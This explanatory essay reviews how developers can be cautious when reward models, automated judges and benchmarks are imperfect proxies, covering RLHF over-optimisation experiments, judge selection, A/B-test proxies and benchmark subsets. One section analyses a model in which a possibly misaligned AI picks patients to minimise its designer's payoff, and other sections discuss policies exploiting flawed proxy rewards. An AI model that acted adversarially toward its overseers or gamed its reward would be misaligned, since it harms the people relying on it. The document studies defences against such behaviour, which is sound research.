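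The developer can use the correlation guarantee to apply the idea to policies. If she only needs to do no worse than the reference policy, the policy used above to illustrate that guarantee is good enough at any correlation of 0.5 or higher. Even without an exact range, she can ask whether new prompts or changed preferences could plausibly push the correlation below 0.5, and stop training earlier if they could.

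## How much performance does caution cost?

In the three-model example, a developer who moves from C to B lowers the best-case quality by 8 points, from 92 to 84, and raises the worst case by 17, from 35 to 52. Moving from B to A lowers the best case by another 10 points and raises the worst case by only 8, so she gives up more than twice as much best-case quality for each point of worst-case improvement as she did in the first move.

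Those figures are invented. Economists have worked out how much performance caution loses in a general model, and several research groups have trained AI systems cautiously and measured how well they performed.

### When each gain costs an equal loss

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who hands decisions to an AI without knowing whether it shares her goals. In their main example, treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share p of a group the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI has more information about each patient, such as scans or doctors' notes, and she can't check how the AI uses it. But she can count treatments, so she fixes the share of the group that the AI treats and lets it pick the patients.

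The decision-maker doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and will pick patients to maximise her payoff, or misaligned and will pick them to minimise it. She also doesn't know how much the extra information reveals about who would benefit. In the best case both unknowns are in her favour, and in the worst case both are against her. She weighs the two cases using Hurwicz's rule, with weight η on the worst. The *risk-reward frontier* is the set of best-case and worst-case payoff pairs in which she can't raise one payoff without lowering the other.

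Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of the patients, and the AI's information might identify them perfectly. An aligned AI that treats 4/9 of the group chooses exactly the patients who benefit, for an average payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI that treats the same number chooses only patients whom the treatment harms, for an average payoff of −4/9. Treating nobody yields 0, so the possible loss from treatment is as large as the possible gain. If the designer halves the number of treatments, she halves both the possible gain and the possible loss.

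Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one tradeoff holds for every p when the AI's information is unrestricted. If the treatment would help 70% of patients, treating everyone yields 0.4. Letting the AI choose which 70% to treat yields between 0.1 and 0.7, up to 0.3 less or 0.3 more than treating everyone. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore ignore the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should rely on the AI fully. Changing the number of treatments only moves her along the same one-for-one tradeoff.

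### Better terms from limited information

The designer can give up less performance for the same caution by restricting what the AI learns about each patient, for example by withholding some variables or making them less detailed. In the model, she sets limits on the chance of success given everything the AI sees. If the lower limit is t, the AI can't single out any set of patients whose success rate is below t, so even a misaligned AI has to treat some people who benefit.

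The table continues the example with p = 4/9. The AI treats a share (p − t)/(1 − t) of the group, which is the largest share that could consist entirely of patients who benefit.

| Lower limit t | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Possible loss per unit of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.444 | −0.444 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 31% | 0.306 | −0.183 | 0.60 |
| 33.3% | 17% | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.33 |
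| 40% | 7% | 0.074 | −0.015 | 0.20 |

Tighter limits give the designer a better trade-off but reduce how much she can gain. If her η is 5/8, the best lower limit is one third, which gives her a weighted payoff of 1/36. Her payoff is 0 if she ignores the AI and −1/9 if she gives it unrestricted information and lets it treat 4/9 of the group.

The best restriction applies in only one direction. Treatment would harm most patients in this group, so the AI may identify people who are certain to benefit but not people who are certain to be harmed. If treatment would help most of the group, the designer treats people by default and worries that a misaligned AI will withhold treatment from those who need it. She therefore lets the AI identify people who would be harmed and limits its ability to identify those who would benefit.

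The lower limit can't exceed p, because the group's average success rate is p. In a group where p is less than half, the possible loss per unit of gain therefore can't fall below 1 − 2p. It can fall to 0.11 when p is 4/9, but only to 0.8 when p is 10%. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups whose success rates are 4/9, 70% and 10%. Their formulas imply that, as the designer becomes more cautious, she stops relying on the AI in the 10% group when η reaches about 0.56, in the 70% group at about 0.71 and in the 4/9 group at about 0.90. With unrestricted information, she would stop in all three at 0.5.

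The result suggests why the performance lost to caution could vary so much between cases. A developer who knows nothing about where a proxy's errors lie has to give up possible gains to avoid possible losses. If she has evidence that rules out the most damaging errors, she can get the same protection while giving up less. The result doesn't measure how much performance cautious training would lose, because a reward model isn't an adversary. The analysis also covers only a single round of decisions by an AI that is either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and it assumes that the designer can find information with exactly the limits she wants.

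### Regret against worst-case value in training

Wang and colleagues compared the regret rule with the worst-case value rule by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. For prompts, they used the opening messages from a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, holding back 512 for testing. The model wrote 16 responses to each training prompt, each at most 128 tokens (word fragments) long. Training lasted 300 updates, and they ran each experiment with five random seeds.

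The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters. A separate reward model provided the gold reward. It was not used to update the policy, but it had labelled the 20,000 pairs of responses on which the researchers fine-tuned the proxy.

The ordinary methods were PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached, with the proxy reward and the KL divergence at that point. Rewards are improvements over the initial policy.

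| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Two other published defences against over-optimisation reached 0.96 and 0.87. Compared with GRPO, worst-case training lost 0.48, or 38% of the improvement, while the full regret method gained 0.16.

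Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst-case value rule is too pessimistic, but their other results make that explanation less convincing. An overly cautious policy should stay closer to the initial model or earn a lower proxy reward, and the worst-case policy did neither. It moved about as far from the initial model as the full regret policy and earned almost the same proxy reward, yet its gold reward was only 55% as high. The gap between its proxy and gold rewards, which worst-case training was meant to limit, was 1.76, wider than GRPO's 1.53. The fault may lie in the rule itself or in the approximation the researchers used to train with it.

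The full regret method also differs from the worst-case method in more than its decision rule. It spreads its bonus over all the sampled responses and lets the error budget grow as the policy moves, while the worst-case method used a fixed budget. The simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, reached 1.17, well above the worst-case method's 0.79 but slightly below both PPO and GRPO. The regret rule therefore beat PPO and GRPO only with the refinements, and the experiment doesn't show how similar refinements would have affected the worst-case value rule.

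Tuning may also account for some of the advantage. The researchers tried 20 combinations of how fast the budget grows and how widely the bonus is spread for the full regret method, but they report no comparable search for the other methods. They chose the fastest growth rate they tried, so a faster one might have done better. They plot the variation between seeds but don't give standard deviations for the peaks, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.16 lead over GRPO is due to chance.

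None of the runs penalised the policy for moving away from the initial model. Wang and colleagues left this penalty out because it limits how far a policy can follow a flawed proxy but doesn't correct the proxy. This is reasonable, but the penalty is the most familiar form of caution and many developers already use it, so they would need to know whether the regret method improves on it.

Peak gold reward also overstates how well every method would do in practice, because finding the peak requires the gold reward. A developer who has only the proxy doesn't know when to stop optimizing, so a method whose gold reward stays near its peak for a long time could be better for her than one with a higher peak and a sharp fall.

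The proxy's accuracy also affected the results. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the proxy as it was before fine-tuning, when it agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, compared with 85.7% in the main experiment. The gaps between the methods' results widened. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the gaps narrowed, including for the worst-case method. A developer with a very accurate proxy may therefore lose little performance by being cautious, but also has less need for caution.

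### A worst-case method that stayed competitive

The experiments on correlated proxies are more favourable to the worst-case value rule. Liu and colleagues tested their version in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, and compared it mainly with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They trained each policy with five random seeds. In the language-model setting, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward.

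In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model settings, the paper's policies had the highest worst-case return, and the paper describes their true rewards as competitive with those of the other methods. If so, the extra protection reduced true reward only slightly. But the comparison is between two cautious methods, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost by being cautious at all.

The worst-case return is also a weak test of the method, because the method trains policies to maximise it. A high score shows that training worked as intended, but not that the uncertainty set contains the rewards people care about. The researchers also left out any run in which a policy did something the reference policy never does, and reported separately how often this happened. They had to exclude these runs to keep the score finite, but a cautious developer would worry most about this behaviour.

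Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomato watering and the language model. These values aren't estimates of how accurate the proxies were. The guarantee normally rises with r, so if the researchers scored each policy at the r used to train it, perfect training would always have led them to choose the highest r they tried, which means trusting the proxy most. Values as low as 0.3 would then suggest that errors in training or estimation influenced the choice.

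Part of the difference between the published methods came from how well the researchers had implemented them. Both methods use a network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. In the original code of Laidlaw and colleagues, this network received only a few updates at each stage of training and estimated the distance poorly. When Liu and colleagues trained it more thoroughly, the older method's worst-case return rose, and its policy spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never reached.

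In the traffic and pandemic settings, the researchers also ran a test that depended less on the worst case. For each of several correlations, they evaluated the trained policies, without retraining, on 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at random. Over a wide range of correlations, the policy trained with the worst-case value rule had the highest average reward and the least variation, so caution can improve the average as well as the minimum. However, every reward in the test was a weighted sum of listed features, and people's goals may not resemble a random draw from such sums.

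### Earlier work with ensembles

Ensembles of reward models provided some of the first evidence on caution in training language models. Coste and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2023. *Helping or Herding?*, from the same year, reported less encouraging ones because the models in an ensemble shared mistakes.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) argues against relying on the worst case alone. A policy trained that way may do only moderately well under every reward model. Worst-case training also depends on a precise description of the uncertainty set, which is difficult to give for language models, and it ignores the information in a good best estimate of the reward. The paper's method therefore combines worst-case performance with performance under the best estimate.

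The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for a response's reward. The head with the smallest standard deviation provides the best estimate, and all the heads together form the uncertainty set.

An artificial example with 8 prompts and 8 responses, only one of them correct for each prompt, illustrates the benefit. A perfect annotator supplied the comparisons, but they covered only some of the responses, and ordinary training on a single reward model failed to find the best policy. Training succeeded after three more reward models were added, each trained from a different random starting point, with a weight of 0.4 on ordinary performance and 0.6 on the worst case. On real language models, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* reports better results than standard training across several benchmarks, and greater stability in long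 runs. It also argues that underrating responses does less harm over long training than overrating them, which favours taking a minimum.

Ensembles did less well in the 2026 experiments. Wang and colleagues' ensembles reached 0.94 and 1.00, while PPO with a single proxy reached 1.20. In Liu and colleagues' language-model setting, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case return than the method they proposed.

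These results don't show that caution lowers an ensemble's performance. Wang and colleagues built their ensemble from five small models of other types instead of five copies of the main proxy, so its members may have been less accurate. Within that ensemble, subtracting the variance raised the peak from 0.94 to 1.00, so the more cautious score did slightly better.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

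The published figures can't be combined into a single estimate of how much caution reduces performance. Wang and colleagues limit the total error for each prompt, while Liu and colleagues fix a correlation, so "worst case" means different things in the two studies. The rewards are also on different scales. Each group tested its own method, which it probably knew how to tune better than the rival methods.

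Another weakness of the language-model experiments is that their gold rewards come from models. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long responses, a policy that learns to write longer ones will seem to have improved. In the main experiment of Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning also trained the proxy to imitate the gold model's labels, so the test couldn't reveal any mistakes that the two models shared.

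A fair test would need researchers with no stake in any of the methods. They would train the same policy on the same reward model under each rule, and also with an ordinary KL penalty. The error ranges would come from a single audit, whose human ratings they could use to calculate a correlation for one method and a limit on total error for another. They would give every method the same number of tuning runs and decide when to stop training without consulting the final judges.

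Those judges should be people who compare responses without knowing which method produced them. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, would provide a second measure. With about 2,500 independent comparisons, a preference rate of 52% would be two standard errors above an even split. More training runs would also make differences between methods easier to detect. If the gold reward had a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, a difference of 0.16 between two methods would be about 1.3 standard errors with five runs per method and 2.5 with twenty.

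The researchers should repeat all this with several reward models, some accurate and some with a serious flaw that the audit is likely to miss, and include prompts unlike those in the audit. Testing both kinds of reward model would show how much performance caution gives up when the reward model is accurate and how much loss it prevents when the reward model is flawed.

A developer deciding whether to use a cautious rule needs to know how much it loses when the proxy is sound and how much it saves when the proxy is seriously flawed. Suppose it loses 0.5 points in the first case and saves 2 points in the second. The rule then raises the average result if more than one proxy in five is seriously flawed. If it saved only 0.5 points, more than half of the proxies would have to be seriously flawed for the rule to raise the average.

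## Do evaluation measures call for a different rule from training rewards?

The evidence on the drawbacks of caution comes from training, where an algorithm needs a score for every response. A developer comparing finished systems needs less information. If a judge overrates every system by 5 points, the developer still picks the right winner. She can also consider several measures separately, whereas training has to combine them into a single change to the policy.

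Training can also try an enormous number of responses and reinforce those the proxy overrates, while a release decision may compare only a handful of systems. Even then, the winner's score tends to be too high. If ten systems are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score is on average about 3 points too high. Developers increase this inflation by tuning their systems to the measure. With the same random error, a team that tries 100 equally good variants on a benchmark and reports the best result overstates that variant's quality by about 5 points on average.

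### Shared and independent error

Suppose an automated judge scores two systems 71 and 68, and each score may be off by up to 4 points. The true qualities lie between 67 and 75 and between 64 and 72. If the errors are independent, so that any combination is possible, the higher-scoring system could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 11 points better than the other, and the developer can't tell which is better. But if the whole error is a bias that affects both scores equally, the difference of 3 points is exactly right, even though each system's quality is still known only to within 4 points.

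Most real errors combine a shared bias with a separate error in each score. If the shared bias can be any size and each separate error is at most c points, the true difference lies between 3 − 2c and 3 + 2c, so the order is certain when c is below 1.5. A developer who wants to rank systems should therefore find out how much of the error is separate, and may be able to ignore the rest.

Correlated errors made an ensemble of reward models less accurate, because averaging could not remove them, but they make a comparison between two systems more accurate, because they partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points when the errors are uncorrelated and 1.3 when their correlation is 0.8. Testing both systems on the same prompts helps because a batch of unusually hard prompts lowers both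 scores.

The developer can't assume that a bias is shared just because the same judge produced both scores. Suppose the judge adds 1 point for every 100 words. If both systems average 300 words per response, both scores are 3 points too high and the gap is correct. If the leader averages 400 words and its rival 50, their scores are too high by 4 points and half a point. Their true qualities are then 67 and 67.5, so the rival is slightly better. Tuning makes unequal biases more likely, because a team that discovers that longer responses score higher will exploit this, while its competitors may not. To check, the developer can have people rate a sample of responses from each system and see whether the judge overrates both by the same amount.

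### When the ranges allow only a partial ranking

Now a third system scores 62, and each score can again be off by up to 4 points independently. The third system's quality lies between 58 and 66, so it is certainly worse than the system that scored 71. The system that scored 68 can't be ranked against either of the others. The result is a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs and leaves others unranked.

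A leaderboard can show which pairs the evidence separates and leave the rest unranked, because nobody has to act on a complete ranking. Reporting the unranked pairs as ties would be a mistake. If 71 tied with 68 and 68 tied with 62, then 71 would also have to tie with 62, but the evidence separates those two scores.

A company that will deploy one of the systems has to choose among them. It can eliminate the third system and then, if the remaining error comes from a small sample, pay for more ratings. If it can't wait, it should choose the system that scored 71, which is the best choice under the worst-case value rule, the worst-case regret rule and a comparison of midpoints. These rules can give different results only when the ranges have different widths. If the leader's score were 71 ± 8 and its rival's 68 ± 2, the rival would be the better choice under the worst-case value rule, because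 its lowest value is 66 and the leader's is 63. The leader would still be the better choice under the regret rule, because its largest regret is 7 and the rival's is 13.

Using several measures leaves more pairs of systems unranked, because one system is clearly better only if it does at least as well on every measure. If two systems are evenly matched and five measures are unrelated, the chance that one system wins on all five is about 6%. A developer therefore has good reason to be selective about which measures and judges she uses.

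### Choosing a judge when several ratings are reasonable

People usually choose the automated judge that agrees most with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine how this method performs when a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable. The paper is the final version of the work on missing gold labels described earlier, with more commercial models and a revised estimate of the loss in performance. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 models, judges chosen by the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by the paper's proposed method.

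*Forced choice*, which makes a rater pick one answer, can hide how many raters would accept a label. Suppose raters must label two comments toxic or not toxic. For the first comment, 40% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept both. If the raters who accept both split evenly, 55% answer "toxic". For the second comment, 55% accept only "toxic" and 45% accept only "not toxic", so 55% also answer "toxic". But 70% of raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment, compared with 55% for the second. A moderator who removes anything that at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the first comment, but the forced-choice results are the same for both.

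Guerdan and colleagues prove that a forced-choice task cannot reveal which sets of answers raters accept unless it has a separate option for every such set, for example a "maybe" for people who accept both answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their toxicity task, this moved Mistral Small from seventh to first among eight judges. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best judge under forced choice, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

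An earlier version of the paper shows that the choice can depend on something the existing labels don't show. It used online comments from a public collection that combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one group. Some raters in that group might also have accepted "toxic", but the data don't show how many. The table gives the share of comments on which each judge led to the same decision as the human ratings, for different assumptions about that number.

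| Share of the merged group who would accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

If the share could be any of these values, the worst-case value rule favours Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose lowest result is 42%. The worst-case regret rule favours Mistral Small, whose largest regret is 55 points, compared with 58 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Weighting the five rows equally favours Claude Sonnet 3.5 again. Arguing about the rule would be wasteful here, because asking some raters to mark every reasonable answer would directly narrow the range of possible shares. The developer should choose one judge if the share is below 20% and the other if it is above 30%.

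The same version also reports simulations in which random mistakes by human raters interfered less with selecting a judge than forced choice did. Guerdan and colleagues explain that mistakes in the human labels alone have a limited effect on the judges' ranking because every judge is compared against the same faulty labels. Forced choice also distorts the judges' ratings, and can do so in a different direction from the human ratings.

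### Learning from past experiments

A developer with records of earlier decisions can check how well a measure predicted the outcome she cared about. Internet companies do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Their *north star* is the measure of success that matters most, such as whether customers keep their subscriptions. It often changes too little in one test to show a clear result, so companies also use more sensitive proxies.

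*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting movements in the long-term target. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to estimate how often each measure gives a false alarm, misses a real effect or points in the wrong direction. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses past experiments to build a composite proxy.

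A more recent method keeps the north star in the decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives a weight of a to the estimated effect on the proxy and 1 − a to the estimated effect on the north star. The company launches a new version if the blend is significantly above zero. The weights should maximise the expected gain in the north star, and for large enough experiments they are approximately proportional to

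(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ · Γ.

Σ describes how the true effects on the two measures vary together across experiments, and Ω describes the noise in individual users' results. Γ contains the covariance of each measure's true effect with the north star's, z is the cutoff for significance, and n is the number of users in each group. A precise proxy gets more weight in small experiments, but as n grows, the noise term vanishes and all the weight moves to the north star.

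Chou applied this to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, with 50 treatment groups. The north star metric was plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come earlier and matter less to the company. The spread of effects on clicks was about 12 times the typical standard error, compared with 2 times for plays. About 60% of the treatments had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. With fewer than roughly 2 million users per group, the best blend used only clicks. At the median size of about 5 million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks, and at 25 million about 10%.

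The blend had a higher expected return than either measure alone at every size observed. The method chooses the weights to maximise that return, so this result is not an independent test. Chou also assumes that new experiments come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a team starts designing versions to attract clicks, it could weaken the relationship the weights depend on.

The paper's simulations show why a larger sample can't fix a flawed proxy. If the two measures' true effects have a correlation of 0.8 across experiments, a new version can affect the proxy without affecting the north star, and a larger experiment detects that effect on the proxy more reliably. With Chou's simulation settings, a company that looks only at the proxy would launch a version with no effect on the north star about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and about 45% of the time with 20,000. A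 company that looks only at the north star would launch it 5% of the time at either size.

An AI developer could use the same approach if she had benchmark scores and later measures of user benefit for enough past releases. Those records would give her evidence for the weights, which an error range does not provide. With only two or three releases, she would be guessing the weights.

### A small set that represents a larger one

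Developers often have far more measures than they can practically run. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has over 200, and its "Lite" version uses 24. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) study when such a selection represents the full collection. They use *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and treat each measure as a voter that ranks the systems.

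They give two definitions of a representative selection. *Positional representation* requires that a system ranked highly on enough of the original measures also rank highly on some of the selected ones. The user chooses a group size g. For every r, a system among the top r on at least ℓ · g of the original measures must be among the top r on at least ℓ of the selected ones. For example, if there are 100 measures and g is 10, a system that ranks first on 23 of them must rank first on at least 2 of the selected measures.

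That definition allows a system to gain support, because every selected measure could rank it first. *Positional proportionality* prevents this by requiring that, for every system and every r, the share of selected measures that place the system among the top r be within ε of the share in the full collection. If ε is 0.04, a system that ranks first on 20% of the original measures must rank first on 16% to 24% of the selected ones.

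Procaccia and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to achieve positional representation. It sorts each system's rankings into groups of g, starting with the highest, and then repeatedly adds the measure that covers the most uncovered groups. For n measures and m systems, it selects at most on the order of (n/g) · log m measures. Any valid selection needs at least n/g measures, rounded down, and some collections need nearly as many as the upper bound allows.

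For positional proportionality, log(2m)/ε² measures always suffice, and some collections need that many, up to a constant factor. These guarantees can be too weak to help in practice. Procaccia and colleagues tested their methods on 141 of the BIG-bench measures and m = 120 systems. With ε at 0.2, the formula gives about 137 measures, so the guarantee would remove the need for only about four.

The actual results were much better than the guarantees. They compared their selections with those already in use for three collections:

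| Collection | Measures | Existing selection | Systems or hospitals ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 24 | 120 |
| HELM, another set of language-model tests | 34 | 7 | 67 |
| California hospital safety | 50 | 12 | 282 |

In all three, the greedy algorithm found a smaller selection that guaranteed representation for a smaller g. An exact search also found smaller selections with a lower ε. For the hospitals, adding fewer than five measures to the existing selection reduced ε considerably.

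Proportionality also approximately preserves the results of many rules for combining rankings. If a rule gives a system 1 point for coming first, 0 for coming last and something in between for other positions, the system's average score on the selection will be within ε of its average on the full collection. Two systems whose averages differ by less than 2ε could still swap places.

Selecting a representative set of measures does not make them accurate. Procaccia and colleagues assume that the full collection captures what the user wants, and they acknowledge that the selection will reproduce its biases. If every test favours long responses, so will a perfectly representative selection. If someone adds 50 near-copies of one coding test to 100 other measures, the copies make up a third of the collection and can take up roughly a third of the places. A more general version of the method lets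 the user define groups, such as languages or levels of difficulty, but it still allocates places by the number of measures in each group.

The method also treats each ranking as exact, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20, even if the measure's error range is 4 points wide. A developer should therefore remove faulty measures and near-copies before making the selection. She should also repeat the selection when new kinds of system appear, because the selected measures may not represent how those systems rank.

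### Should inconsistent measures stay?

A representative selection may include measures that contradict one another. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers should keep such measures. They focus on qualities like fairness and privacy, where meeting one definition can make it impossible to meet another.

Their main example concerns systems that flag people, for instance as likely to default on a loan. Let p be the share of a group who will actually default, PPV the share of flagged people who default, and FNR the share of defaulters the system misses. The share of reliable borrowers whom the system wrongly flags must be

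p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Suppose a system that flags likely defaulters has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in two groups of borrowers, but half of the first group will default and only a fifth of the second. The system then wrongly flags 20% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 5% in the second, so reliable borrowers in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged. No system can equalise all three rates unless the groups default at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

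Dai and Xiao give three reasons to keep all such measures. First, people disagree about fairness, and removing a measure removes somebody's view from the evaluation. Second, a concept like fairness may have no single definition, so each measure captures a part that the others miss. Third, a system that must satisfy conflicting measures is less able to exploit the flaws of any one of them. They cite a medical-imaging study in which adding a privacy requirement lowered accuracy by 2% at the original hospital but raised it by 5% at other hospitals.

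They consider the objection that the benefit comes from having diverse measures and that inconsistency is only an unfortunate side effect. They largely accept this, but reply that diverse measures nearly always conflict in practice, so a developer who insists on consistency will end up discarding some of the diversity. They also answer the complaint that regulators need a clear standard by saying that a regulator can set a tolerance for each measure. They cite tests on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several incompatible definitions of fairness at once.

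The argument is persuasive for measures of different things people value, but it doesn't cover measures that disagree because one is wrong. If two judges grade the same answers to mathematics problems and report 90% and 60% correct, at least one has made mistakes, and keeping both scores would preserve an error. The developer can distinguish these cases by asking whether a well-informed person could accept both results as true. Such a person could accept both fairness results, because each correctly measures a different rate, but not both mathematics scores, so there the developer should check the answers.

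Keeping every measure also makes it easier to choose a flattering one after seeing the results. With 20 measures, most systems will lead on at least one. Before testing, the developer should say which measures will count towards a decision and what results she will accept.

### Thresholds, rankings and monitoring panels

The worst-case value rule fits a release threshold best, because users experience the system's actual quality and a shared bias doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a fixed standard. If the minimum standard is 65 and each score may be off by 4 points, the system that scored 71 passes because its quality is at least 67, but the system that scored 68 fails because its quality could be 64. If the developer chose the system for its high score, she should test it again on fresh prompts before applying the threshold. She can use differences between scores only if the requirement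 is relative, such as doing no worse than the current system under the same judge.

To rank systems, an evaluator should start with the range of possible differences between each pair and leave a pair unranked when its range includes zero. If she has to pick one system, the worst-case regret rule suits the task because it uses those differences and so accounts for shared error, which the worst-case value rule does not. With good records of past releases, she could use weights instead.

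A monitoring panel, by contrast, is meant to reveal unexpected problems after release. Positional representation can help the developer choose a small set of measures, but she should then watch each one separately, because a weighted average or a compromise formula could hide a problem. On a panel of five equally weighted measures, the average would stay the same if safety fell by 10 points and the other four each rose by 2.5.

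She can give each measure its own alarm limit and compare new scores with earlier ones from the same judge, so a constant bias cancels. The limits can't be too tight. If each of 20 unrelated measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks, and her team will soon learn to ignore the alarms.
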